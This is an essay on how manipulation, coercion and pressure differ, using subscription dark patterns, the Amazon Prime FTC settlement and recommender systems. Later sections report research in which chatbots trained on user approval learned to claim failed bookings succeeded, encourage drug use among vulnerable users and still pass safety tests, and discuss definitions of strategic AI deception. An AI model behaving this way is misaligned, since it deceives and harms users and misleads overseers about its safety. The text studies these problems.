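Another response is to judge an influence by the choices it tends to produce. Advice to eat nutritious food usually leads parents to choices they would endorse, so one unlucky case does not make it manipulative. This handles rare accidents well, but it helps less when a true argument regularly leads people to poor choices. Suppose the photo company's accurate page mentions a new editing tool, and most people who renew for the tool hardly ever open it and would have cancelled on full reflection. By this test, the page has a manipulative tendency, even if the company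 did not know this and users were free to consider how often they edit photos.

It seems right that the company should change the page once it finds out, and a company that kept the page to profit from the mistake would be open to serious criticism. But the page would have the same effect on users before and after the discovery, and the difference would be in what the company knew and was willing to exploit.

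#### A trick that someone is glad of

A man has wanted for years to start running. An exercise app falsely tells him that three of his friends have already been out this morning. The message gets him out of the house, and before long he runs every week. He would have endorsed this change beforehand, and he endorses it now. When he learns about the lie, he may well be glad that he runs but annoyed at how the app got him to do it.

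If manipulation requires a change that the person would not endorse, the app did not manipulate him. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would disagree. They argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that manipulating people is harmful even when it leads them more effectively towards their own goals, because the basic harm is to how they decide. They imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit suddenly disappears. He would be happy, but perhaps also confused and suspicious about why.

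They also allow that a benefit can outweigh this harm, for example when manipulating someone is the only way to save his life. The runner's better health might therefore be a reason to excuse the app, but on their view, whether the app manipulated him is a separate question. The effect theorist has more trouble separating the two questions, because on that theory a good enough result means there was no manipulation to excuse.

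As with the false countdown, the effect theorist can object to the lie as deception, but that objection does not cover influence without false statements. Susser and his co-authors describe a psychiatrist whose advertisements appear only to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they are thought to feel worst. Susser and his co-authors would condemn the tactic as manipulative even if the contact details were accurate and a patient who made an appointment was grateful for the treatment. Readers may be less sure about this than about the lie to the runner, since reaching people when they most need help is sometimes kind. Still, anyone who does object to the advertisement is not objecting to a false belief, and need not think the appointment was a bad choice.

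A more promising change is to ask whether people would endorse how the influence worked on them, as well as the result. The runner endorses running but objects to the lie, so the app manipulated him. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* supports this test with its idea of autonomy, which involves deciding for reasons that one recognises and endorses as one's own. People do not have to reflect on every decision, provided they could in principle reflect on their reasons and endorse them. But the revised test classifies influence partly by how it works, with the affected person as the judge. It also needs a limit on which objections count, because a man who hates being lectured might object to a sound argument about his drinking, and his objection would not make the argument manipulative.

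There is also a practical difference. *Drawing a line between persuasion and manipulation*, a book chapter for designers, says that working backwards from harm is useful for enforcers and investigators but less useful for designers who want to do the right thing before any harm occurs. The designers of the running app can find out today whether the three friends went running, but they cannot be certain which users will be glad of the message in a year's time.

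### Frightening pictures and maths exercises

Graphic cigarette warnings are a hard case for the effect theorist as well as for Sunstein, because smokers may differ about whether they welcome the result. Suppose one smoker has been trying to give up, and a picture of a diseased lung finally makes her stop. Another has thought carefully about the risks and prefers to go on smoking, but the same picture upsets him so much that he stops too. If only unwelcome changes count as manipulation, the warning manipulated him but not her. A government can't print a different packet for each of them. If it judges the warning by its general tendency, whether the warning is manipulative will depend on how many smokers want to stop, and that could change from year to year even if the picture stays the same.

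Looking at the method avoids this result, but the case is still difficult. The picture's use of fear doesn't settle whether it is manipulative, since El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning can take relevant emotions into account, and fear of a serious disease is relevant to a decision about smoking. It matters more whether the picture gives a fair impression of the danger. If it presented a very rare disease as the usual result of smoking, it would misrepresent the risk even to people who were delighted to have stopped. Even if the picture were accurate, people could still disagree about how much fear should influence the decision.

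The effect theorist has a better answer when exercises are chosen to improve learning. Suppose Carroll, Chan and colleagues' maths tutoring program picks each exercise because earlier students who did it went on to solve harder problems. The student doesn't know why a particular exercise comes next, but she would presumably endorse the result, since she uses the program to learn maths. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many people willingly sign up for persuasive techniques in educational coaching, weight management and learning new skills.

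A method-based definition can reach the same verdict, because the student works through each problem with her own reasoning. The two approaches give different verdicts if the program also learns to exaggerate students' progress on its progress bar because this makes them practise longer. Suppose the exaggerated bar raises test scores as much as a better choice of exercises would. Students might endorse the extra practice in both cases, but those who signed up to have a program choose their exercises did not thereby agree to be misled about their progress.

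## Where pressure and obstruction become coercion

The photo company's threat to delete users' photos (e) produced the same 300 renewals as the accurate information (a) and the false countdown (c), so a definition of manipulation based on success also covers coercion and honest persuasion. Philosophers have also debated whether an attempt must succeed to count as coercion, and have mostly kept that condition.

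### Nozick's conditions

Most recent work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, P coerces Q into not doing A when six conditions hold:

- P aims to keep Q from doing A.
- P communicates a claim to Q.
- According to the claim, if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
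- Q finds the claim credible.
- Q does not do A.
- Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to make that consequence less likely.

Design (e) can meet all six, with cancelling as A. The company wants to keep a user from cancelling and tells her it will delete her photos the same day if she does. She believes this and renews, partly to save the photos. The company need not intend to delete anything, because Nozick requires only that she find the threat credible.

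Under the fifth condition, an attempt counts as coercion only if it succeeds. If the message drove away nobody who would otherwise have renewed, then about 800 users began to cancel and saw it, 700 of them left anyway, and about 100 stayed. On Nozick's account, the company coerced at most those 100 and only tried to coerce the other 700, even if some of them lost every picture they had.

According to Kiener in *Coercion*, most theorists agree with Nozick that "coerce" is a success verb, although many drop the success requirement when they are not discussing consent or blame. One reason for dropping it, given in the encyclopedia's entry, is that only the victim's mood that day may separate a threat that works from one that fails. Some writers therefore say that coercion requires success but that a failed attempt can still be coercive. Noggle similarly distinguishes acting manipulatively from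 actually manipulating someone.

Even for Nozick, success counts as coercion only if it comes about in the right way. Kiener describes a robbery victim who thinks the gun is a fake but hands over the money out of pity. The robber gets what he wanted without coercing anyone. Likewise, a user might disbelieve the deletion message but decide to stay after coming across an old holiday album while leaving, and the company would still count her among its 300 renewals.

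### Threats, offers and baselines

An ordinary offer has the same form as a threat. A robber will hurt a passer-by unless she hands over her valuables, and a travel agent will withhold a holiday unless the customer pays for it. To tell the two apart, Nozick compares what happens if the person refuses with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". People can normally keep their valuables without getting hurt, so the robber is making a threat. They don't normally get free holidays, so the travel agent is making an offer.

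A storage company that stops storing people's photos two months after they stop paying is much like the travel agent. Design (e) looks more like the robbery, because a departing customer would expect time to collect her own photos.

But "expect" can mean either what she predicts or what she is entitled to. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes one day to spare him if he does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers, so he counts the proposal as a threat.

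The photo company could try to exploit the same ambiguity by writing same-day deletion into its terms and then, for a year, deleting the photos of everyone who leaves. The message in design (e) would then describe only what usually happens, so if prediction sets the baseline, it would count as a harmless notice instead of a threat.

Another philosopher, Michael Gorr, would always use the recipient's preferences as the baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, on this view, a power company would be coercing customers whenever it threatened to cut them off for not paying, because they would prefer free electricity.

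Alan Wertheimer's moral baseline avoids both problems. On his view, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, often because the other party would violate her rights. The threat coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Design (e) meets the first condition if customers have a right to retrieve their own pictures, whatever the terms say. Whether it meets the second depends on what each customer stands to lose.

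The drawback of a moral baseline is that people must settle what users are entitled to before they can say whether a company coerced anyone. Critics also point out that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing someone legitimately. A moral baseline still seems the better choice for subscription software, because companies have so much control over what is usual.

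Some philosophers think that offers can coerce too. David Zimmerman imagines a destitute person on an island whose only potential employer offers a pittance and stops anyone from building boats. The wage is better than nothing, but Zimmerman compares it with what the person could get if the employer were not in the way. A storage company could do something similar by removing the button that lets users download their albums, then offering half price to anyone who tries to leave. The encyclopedia's entry suggests that in such cases the interference coerces, which here would be the removal of the button, and the offer only takes advantage of it.

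### Having no acceptable alternative

The philosopher Allen Wood describes coercion as taking away a person's acceptable alternatives. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum use his view in *Online Manipulation* to distinguish coercion from manipulation. In their example, a car dealership manager wants her sales team to work longer hours. She can argue that summer evenings bring more customers, or offer overtime pay, and in either case the staff can say no. If she threatens to fire anyone who refuses, people who badly need the job have only one acceptable option.

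A coerced person still has to use her judgement to understand her situation, and she can explain afterwards why she gave in. A user who renews her subscription to save her only wedding pictures, for example, may be reasoning perfectly well.

Whether an alternative is acceptable depends partly on the person's circumstances. An employee with another job lined up may not mind getting fired, and a user with copies of her photos at home can ignore the deletion message. Wood does not think this makes acceptability a matter of opinion, since there can be a fact about whether an alternative is acceptable for a particular person.

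Harry Frankfurt disagrees that coercion leaves judgement intact. He thinks a coercive threat creates a desire so strong that it moves the victim whether or not the victim thinks giving in is reasonable. Few others require this, and it would exclude many ordinary robberies, in which the victim calmly decides to hand over a wallet rather than risk being killed.

If coercion leaves people's judgement intact, an effect theorist might use Tarsney's definition, which relies on what people would endorse on reflection, to distinguish it from manipulation. If the company really will delete a user's photos unless she renews, she might well endorse renewing, so the threat would not be manipulative. If the company is bluffing, she would be better off leaving, so the threat would be manipulative. This is close to what Wood's view suggests. But the definition would not distinguish the real threat from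 a helpful warning, because it does not depend on who created the danger.

### Pressure

Many forms of influence make refusing less attractive but still acceptable. Parents who won't buy the phone put up with more nagging. Someone who resists a guilt trip may feel bad all evening, and someone who won't join in with friends may face some teasing. A shop can create urgency with a real one-day discount, so that a customer who wants to think about it pays more tomorrow. The photo company's false countdown works differently, because users would lose nothing by waiting but believe they would.

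Some philosophers count this kind of non-coercive pressure as manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, most of them accept that there are other kinds of manipulation too. Like Faden and Beauchamp's continuum, Joel Feinberg's "spectrum of force" places manipulation between two extremes, which for Feinberg are compulsion and simple requests. Kligman and Culver say that pressure becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them.

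This makes the difference one of degree, a view that has some support in the literature on coercion. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, describes most accounts since Nozick's as "pressure" accounts, on which coercion works through threats that put pressure on someone's will.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think manipulation differs from coercion in kind, because coercion leaves people's judgement intact and manipulation subverts it. Their argument is convincing for trickery, but less so for nagging. The parents know what the teenager wants and why, and can decide whether some peace is worth the price of a phone. In this respect nagging is more like a very mild threat than a lie. Most plausibly, open pressure differs from coercion in degree, while trickery differs from both in kind.

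The pressure account also needs a lower limit. Overtime pay makes going home early more expensive, but nobody would call it manipulation for that reason alone. Rudinow counts pressure as manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness that will make the target unable to resist. A company that sent sad goodbye messages only to users it had identified as lonely would meet this condition.

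Some writers call guilt and social pressure coercive when they are severe enough. Kiener mentions people who see no morally acceptable alternative to giving a relative a kidney. In another of his examples, researchers in El Paso put mirrors in shopping carts to make shoppers more aware of their weight. One philosopher argues that the shame this causes could be severe enough to make the mirrors coercive.

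Coercion may also have more than one threshold. A threat to break someone's windows could be serious enough to count as wrongful interference, but not serious enough to excuse a killing or invalidate consent to an operation. The photo company might therefore coerce a user enough to justify criticism but not enough to cancel her contract.

### From two minutes to lost photos

Suppose a year's storage costs $40 and a user who wants to cancel values her time at $20 an hour. In money terms, cancelling is worthwhile if it takes less than two hours. The table compares different things she might have to do or give up to cancel.

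| What cancelling involves | Cost to her | Is it sensible to stay? | Is leaving still acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes of clicking | About $0.67 | No | Yes |
| Questions and a phone call, 45 minutes in all (d) | $15 | No | Yes |
| Three hours of phone calls | $60 | Yes | Yes, for most people |
| Same-day deletion of photos she has copied elsewhere (e) | Very little | No | Yes |
| Same-day deletion of her only copies (e) | Something money can't replace | Yes | Probably not |

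A user who gives up on the 45-minute process pays $40 to avoid $15 worth of trouble, which Noggle could call a mistake. If cancelling takes three hours on the phone, staying is the sensible choice, but few people would say she has no acceptable alternative. Giving in can therefore be rational without being coerced. Under the pressure account, the three-hour process can still count as manipulation.

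The two rows for design (e) describe the same message. It may coerce the user with no copies, while the user with copies has little reason to care.

Apart from cost, design (d) also differs from design (e) because the company puts obstacles in users' way instead of threatening to do something to them if they leave. Nozick's conditions require a communicated threat, so they don't cover this case well. Older accounts of coercion included physical force as well as threats, and the encyclopedia's entry on coercion points out that prisons use both, keeping inmates inside with walls and with penalties for escaping. For a deaf user who has understood everything and decided to leave but can't make the required phone call, design (d) may work more like a wall than a threat.

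### The roach motel

Carroll, Chan and colleagues propose that influence people notice is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they don't, so only unnoticed influence can be manipulation. The "roach motel", designers' term for a service that is easy to join and hard to leave, is a useful test of this rule.

By this rule, the tiring cancellation process (d) coerces anyone who sees what the company is doing and objects. But the same paper also cites Wood's definition of coercion, and by that definition the user isn't coerced, because she still has an acceptable alternative even when she faces 45 minutes of questions.

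The rule also puts nearly identical cases in different categories. Suppose two users give up on the fourth page. One realises that the company made the process long on purpose, and the other thinks the website is just badly designed. Under this rule, the company has coerced the first user but may have manipulated the second. If the second user had read an article about roach motels while filling in the form, her case would have changed from possible manipulation to coercion, although the form and the time it took would be the same.

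Hidden options cause the opposite problem. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a search engine could exert coercive power over people who rely on it by hiding some results. But people usually don't know which results they aren't seeing, and if they are unaware of the influence, it isn't coercion under the rule.

Whether assent is "meaningful" is also hard to decide without considering the alternatives. A robbery victim's "yes, take it" doesn't count because refusing could get him killed, but a tired parent's "fine, have the phone" is harder to dismiss. One fix would be to reserve "coercion" for cases where people object and have no acceptable alternative, and to use "pressure" where they object but have an acceptable way to refuse. Most users of a roach motel would then be under pressure, whether or not they had noticed.

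### Amazon Prime

The best-known legal case about a roach motel concerns Amazon Prime, a membership that costs $139 a year or $14.99 a month in the United States. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in June 2023. The FTC alleged that Amazon used confusing pages to enrol people without their knowledge, and made it hard to cancel so that members would stay. Internal Amazon documents included the remark that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world".

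Amazon settled in September 2025, a few days into a jury trial and before any verdict. It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and refund $1.5 billion to about 35 million customers (Fortune, 2025). According to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), neither Amazon nor the two executives the FTC had also sued admitted guilt, and Amazon said it worked hard to make joining and cancelling clear and simple.

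Lake reported in *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers* that a revised order had since raised the maximum refund from $51 to $200 and made all remaining payments automatic. The FTC (2026) announced additional payments that September, and Dollinger (2026) reported in *Amazon Prime users to receive automatic refunds up to $200* that they would continue through April 2027.

If the FTC's allegations are right, most of the people who failed to cancel were probably not coerced in Wood's sense, because leaving was a nuisance but still an acceptable choice. Someone who valued their time at $20 an hour should have been willing to spend nearly seven hours cancelling to save $139. People are more likely to have given up because they were confused, tired or putting it off than because they sensibly decided that leaving wasn't worth the effort.

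The original refund terms covered people who started cancelling online but did not finish, and people who accepted a "Save Offer" by mistake, according to *Historic $2.5B Amazon Prime FTC Settlement Offers Major Refunds for Consumers Nationwide*. Those who accepted an offer by mistake had misunderstood something, while some who did not finish may have understood every page and run out of patience. Others may have read about the benefits and changed their minds, which would look the same in Amazon's records. An unfinished cancellation therefore does not show how the company influenced each customer, though it is a practical basis for a refund.

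TheWrap's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Allegations* reported that the settlement also required Amazon to let customers cancel by the same method they used to sign up. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime, and could no longer use one that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". That wording put mild pressure on customers by making refusal of a membership sound like turning down a gift, but it left them free to refuse.

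### Amazon's book recommendations

People may also find it hard to leave a pattern of recommendations. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) investigated whether Amazon's book recommender had made it harder for users to change their preferences. He used Barrier-to-Exit, a measure that Bogdana Rakova and Rumman Chowdhury had developed for film ratings. It estimates how much effort a user must make to show a recommender that her tastes have changed.

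The calculation starts with a score for the user's interest in a category such as thrillers:

interest = sum over the books she rated of (relevance to the category × her rating)

A reader's usual range is the average of her recent scores, plus or minus two standard deviations. Barrier-to-Exit applies when her score goes above this range and later falls below it, and it equals the sum of the scores in between. If those scores were 6, 5 and 4, her barrier would be 15. If there were only one score, a 5, it would be 5.

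Rystrøm began with about 51 million ratings by some 15 million users between 1998 and 2018. He kept only users who had more than 20 ratings and whose tastes had changed by this definition, which left about 50,000. His statistical model allowed for differences between users and between categories, and for how many books people rated. Barrier-to-Exit rose by about 1.8% a year, which compounds to roughly 43% over 20 years.

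It is unclear how much of this rise the recommender caused. The data contained ratings, but not the recommendations people saw or the books they browsed, and included few observations from the early years. The users were unusually active, so the result may not hold for ordinary customers. The study also had no comparison group without recommendations, so readers' tastes might have begun to change more gradually for other reasons. Rystrøm acknowledges that the study did not find conclusive evidence.

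Rystrøm's title refers to the "coerciveness" of the recommendations, but his text mostly discusses "preference manipulation", and he uses the same measure for both. Coercion seems the less suitable word, because Amazon did not threaten readers who lost interest in thrillers, and they could still search for a cookbook or go to another bookshop. Manipulation is more plausible, since few readers would know how many ratings it takes to change what the software recommends. But a high barrier could also come from a system that was slow to adjust when readers' interests changed. Rystrøm hypothesised that companies have an incentive to make users more predictable, but ratings alone cannot show whether that incentive influenced Amazon's staff or its software.

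## Whether software can manipulate when nobody intends it

In every version of the photo company's false countdown (c) so far, a person chose to use the clock, even if they carelessly copied it from another website. Automated testing can show users the same clock without anybody choosing it.

### A countdown that nobody chose

Suppose the company buys software that builds and tests its renewal pages. The software can include or leave out a customer review, a family photograph, a list of features and a countdown clock, which gives 16 possible pages. The clock's supplier designed it for shops with real one-day sales, and by default it starts at ten minutes whenever someone opens the page. The software shows each page to 1,000 users, then installs the one with the most renewals. The page with only the clock does best, with a renewal rate of 30%, compared with 20% for the page with none of these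 parts.

In groups of this size, two equally good pages would rarely differ by more than about four points, so the clock's success is probably not due to chance. But the software records only which page each user saw and whether she renewed. Nobody at the company decided to tell users that the price was about to rise, and the software cannot represent that claim or check whether it is true.

The tested clock stays on the page because it misleads people into renewing. This differs from a clock that programmers built for a real price rise and then forgot, which stays because nobody has noticed it.

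### How a recommender gains an incentive to change people

A page tester may influence each user only once a year, but a recommender system may deal with the same person every day, so what it shows her now can change what she clicks on later. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) analyses such cases with causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what. A decision node stands for what the system chooses, a utility node for the score its developers train it to raise, and structure nodes for whatever else matters.

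A small diagram for a recommender needs three nodes. The first is the system's action, meaning the posts it shows today. An arrow runs from there to the user's later state, which includes her opinions, moods and tastes. A second arrow runs from her later state to the reward, which is her later clicks. (A fuller diagram would also have an arrow straight from posts to clicks, since people click on things they already like.)

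A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can influence its own reward through that variable. Carroll, Chan and colleagues identify such an incentive by looking for a path from the action to the reward that passes through the variable. Here the path runs from today's posts through the user's later state to her later clicks, so the system has an incentive to change that state.

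To isolate this path, Everitt and colleagues ask how often the user would click on the posts she was going to see anyway if different posts had shaped her opinions. Suppose she clicks on 20% of ordinary posts, but would click on 26% of the same posts after a week of angry political posts. The extra six percentage points come entirely from the change in her opinions.

The incentive to change a user depends on how far into the future the system's reward extends. If developers reward the system only for her next click, it has no incentive to change her to get more clicks later. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that several platforms seem to be considering a switch to long-term measures, originally in part to reduce clickbait. The switch could create an incentive for their systems to change people slowly, in ways that are harder to detect. Even with a short-term reward, a company that repeatedly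 retrains and adjusts its system and always keeps the most profitable version may unintentionally select for long-term influence.

Developers can also hide the incentive from the system, for example by training it on a deliberately false model of the world in which posts don't affect the user's later state. The posts may still change the user, but training no longer rewards the system for that change.

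### Three tests of intent

A system may have an incentive to manipulate users and never learn to do it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention several possible reasons, including too little data, too little training, limited capacity, and settling on a strategy that is good but not the best. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) reports that Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh found that even a simple simulated recommender, trained by trial and error, learned to tamper with its users' preferences. Their simulated users became more polarised when they saw opposing views, so the experiment shows what a system can learn if people react that way, but not how often real feeds tamper with preferences.

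Researchers have proposed several ways to tell whether a system intends what it does. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper written with the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner, starts with intended actions. An agent intended an action if three conditions hold:

- The agent actually performed it.
- The agent had at least one other option.
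- Given the agent's own beliefs and preferences, the action's expected value was at least as high as that of every other option.

A recommender that shows an outrage video because the video has the highest expected score meets all three conditions. But this establishes only that the recommender intended to show the video, not that it intended to make anyone angry.

For that, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a second definition. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if, once that outcome was settled anyway, some other action would be at least as good. In their example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would not bother with the bomb. If Sibella were going to die anyway, he still would. He therefore intends Rufus's death but not hers. (The full definition looks for the smallest set of outcomes that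 removes the agent's reason to act, which allows for agents with more than one aim.)

The same test works on a hypothetical recommender that can show one of two videos. Angry users watch more, so making a user angry raises the later score from 4 to 10.

| Video | Score now | Later score | Total | Total if she becomes angry anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 2 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Cookery | 5 | 4 | 9 | 15 |

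The system shows the outrage video because its total score is 12 and the cookery video's is 9. If the user were going to become angry anyway, the system would do better to show the cookery video, so it shows the outrage video in order to make her angry. Now suppose that the outrage video scores 8 at once and that anger makes no difference to later viewing, which is worth 4 in every case. The totals are still 12 and 9, but the cookery video's total would stay at 9 even if she were going to become angry anyway, so her anger is now a side effect.

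Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws on criminal law instead. On his definition, an agent directly intends a result when it meets four conditions:

- It could have acted differently.
- It can observe or infer the result.
- By its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
- It wants the result, or it had another option that it expected to be less likely to cause the result.

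The second half of the last condition doesn't require the result to benefit the system, although Carroll, Chan and colleagues summarise the whole condition as if it did. If the recommender foresees that the outrage video will make the user angry, and it could have shown the cookery video instead, it intends her anger even if it gains nothing from it. Ashton thinks courts already reason like this about someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head. In law, "oblique" intent also covers side effects that a person knows are virtually certain, such as the passengers' deaths when a man blows up an aircraft for the insurance money.

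Carroll, Chan and colleagues look for signs of planning, and suggest testing for it by adapting a method by Zachary Kenton and colleagues for identifying agents. Researchers change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether its behaviour changes to match. If the system adjusts to keep or increase its influence on a person, the influence looks planned.

### What the page tester intends

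Ashton's conditions give the page tester an intention, but not an intention to mislead. Suppose the result in question is that more people renew. The tester could have acted differently, because it has 16 pages to choose from, and it can observe the result, because it counts renewals. During the test it has no good estimate of what each page will do. Ashton doubts that an algorithm intends the results of its actions while it is still exploring, since it acts to find out what they are. After the test, the tester has a table of 16 renewal rates, which is a very small model of cause and effect. It then installs the clock page, which was the most likely to produce renewals, and from that point on it arguably intends them.

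Under Ashton's definition, the tester does not intend users to believe that the price is about to rise. It cannot observe this belief or infer it from its records, and it has no estimate of what causes it. Ashton also counts the necessary means to an intended result as intended, but this does not make the false belief intended, because he requires an agent to foresee whatever it intends and the tester foresees nothing about beliefs. An honest persuader could share the tester's only intention.

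Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second definition, the answer depends on whose model is used. If an analyst adds a variable for what users believe, the tester counts as having shown the clock in order to create the belief in the price rise, because the plain page would presumably do as well if users were going to believe it anyway. But the definition uses the agent's own model, and the tester's has no such variable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the choice of variables. In one version of their trolley problem, whether someone intends a man's death depends on whether the model separates the trolley's hitting him from his dying.

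The planning test is easier to pass. If users learned to ignore clocks, the next round of testing would replace the clock with something that worked. The tester therefore adapts in a way that maintains its influence, although it does nothing people would normally call planning. Passing this test seems to show that an influence is systematic, which is useful to know, but not that anything has thought about the user.

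### Where the tests give out for language models

Ashton expects some questions of intent to be easier to answer for algorithms than for people. He quotes a judge who told a jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside, and points out that algorithms can be opened up. The page tester can be inspected this way, since its expectations fit in a table with 16 rows.

Any expectations a language model has about how a sentence will affect the reader are spread across billions of unlabelled numbers. Ashton's second and third conditions depend on what the system can observe and foresee, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions also depend on its preferences. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that language models' world models are often implicit and hard to access. They hope that interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside models, will eventually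 help.

Knowing the score a model was trained to maximise does not settle the question of intent either, since the model may have learned guilt trips by imitating people on the internet. It may also use different concepts from ours, so we might not recognise its planning as planning to change someone's mind, even if it has that effect.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Researchers can still train a model on a score that rewards manipulation and see what it learns. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations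 with the latest version of the chatbot, marked the especially well-rated ones thumbs up and the especially badly rated ones thumbs down, and trained it on these marks. They used 128,000 opening situations across four settings.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Users describe a temptation, such as drugs or violence | Support for giving in | To encourage them, sometimes with practical tips |
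| Users ask for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To say the booking had worked, to talk them out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Users wonder whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Users ask about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

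The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Nobody had instructed the chatbot to lie or to encourage drug use. But the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and they say the one about trying something harmful is unrealistic. The booking case is more convincing because it doesn't depend on unusual users. Almost anyone would be pleased to hear that a booking had worked, and the user can't see that the tool failed.

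In the first setting, every user rewarded encouragement to take drugs, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated it with a mixture of users. Those whose backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement, while independent users did not. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their backgrounds and encourage them to take drugs, while giving the rest suitable advice.

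Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's results on safety tests, which could give its developers false confidence. Filtering out bad conversations with another model before training helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

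The researchers also let the trained chatbots reason privately before answering. Some of this reasoning looked like deliberate strategy, but more often it was a strained justification for whatever training had rewarded, which the researchers call "motivated reasoning". The chatbots had not used this kind of reasoning during training, so it may not show why they behaved as they did. The experiment is good evidence that a score can produce selective, harmful influence that nobody asked for, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbots intended that influence.

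### Whether the chatbot is deceiving anyone

There is a similar dispute over AI deception. Behavioural definitions depend only on what a system does. Tarsney, for example, defines deception by its effect on beliefs. Under the philosopher Leonard Dung's minimal definition, a system deceives if it causes false beliefs because doing so serves its goals. Having goals here means only that describing the system in terms of goals helps us predict what it does.

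Thormann argues in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a 2026 work in progress, that both approaches can count honest mistakes as deception. Suppose a chatbot has picked up from internet forums the false claim that there is a seahorse emoji. It tells a user that the emoji exists and links to a forum post as proof. The reply gives the user a false belief, but the chatbot was only passing on what its internal states represented as true.

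Thormann wants a separate definition of strategic deception that doesn't depend on whether AI systems have real beliefs and desires. It uses simpler states that do the same jobs. A belief-like state and a desire-like state together cause behaviour that tends to bring about what the system "wants" if what it "believes" is true, and each can change without the other. Even a thermostat has such states, though only about temperature. A system then strategically deceives someone when three conditions hold:

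- Its behaviour causes the person to believe something false, or keeps them from learning the truth.
- The system has a belief-like state that the thing is false.
- It behaves this way because it has a desire-like state aimed at the person's false belief, and a belief-like state that the behaviour will produce it.

The first condition requires success. If only the other two hold, Thormann speaks of attempted strategic deception.

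The chatbot in the booking experiment probably meets the first two conditions. The user believes that she has a ticket, and the chatbot has received an error message from the tool. The third condition is harder to establish. The chatbot may track what the user believes and say whatever will keep her content, or training may have given it a habit of announcing success after errors, without any internal representation of her beliefs. Thormann compares this kind of habit to an opossum playing dead, which fools predators without any plan to fool them. Tarsney's definition does not distinguish between the two possibilities, which would affect the customer in the same way.

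Thormann proposes a way to look inside language models, where the earlier tests fail. Thormann cites a 2025 study by Wentao Zhu and colleagues, who could tell from a model's internal activity what a character in a story believed and whether the belief was true. Researchers could look for similar activity tracking the user's beliefs when a chatbot gives a deceptive answer, then suppress it and see whether the chatbot becomes worse at deceiving. Thormann thinks that existing studies do not show whether models track how their own words affect other people's beliefs, or whether this guides what they say.

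The two kinds of definition conflict less than they seem to. Thormann acknowledges that neither Tarsney nor Dung set out to define strategic deception, and shares Tarsney's concern with dangerous effects. Thormann claims that a system with strategic states is more likely to succeed because it can adjust to each listener. The chatbot that picked out the vulnerable 2% is a difficult case for this claim, because it adjusted to its users but might have needed only two fixed behaviours to do so, one for each kind of user.

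### Designers, effects and functions

Suppose the photo company's software installs the clock in January. In March, an analyst tells the managers that the clock is raising renewals and that the price isn't going to change. They leave it running until June.

An intent theorist can say that the company began to manipulate its users in March, when the managers knew what the clock was doing and chose to keep it. Ashton's conditions support this date because they require the agent to intend a result at the time of acting, so what the managers learned in March cannot change what they intended in January. If they had deliberately avoided finding out earlier, courts might treat this "wilful blindness" as knowledge. Otherwise, on this view, nobody manipulated the users who renewed in January and February, even though they were misled in the same way as later users.

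In 2020, a court in Singapore faced the related question of when a programmer's knowledge matters. As Ashton recounts, an error at a cryptocurrency exchange had led a trading program to make sales at about 250 times the going rate, using an emergency price its programmer had set nine months earlier. Because the program always did the same thing in the same circumstances, the court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote it. This approach is much harder to apply to software that learns its behaviour after it is written.

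The intent theorist's answer also depends on whether someone notices the manipulation. If a chatbot mistreats only 2% of its users, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing none with a mistreated user. The better a system is at targeting, the longer its designers can remain honestly ignorant. Carroll, Chan and colleagues insist that designers are still responsible for making their systems safe, but designers can have that responsibility without intending to manipulate anyone.

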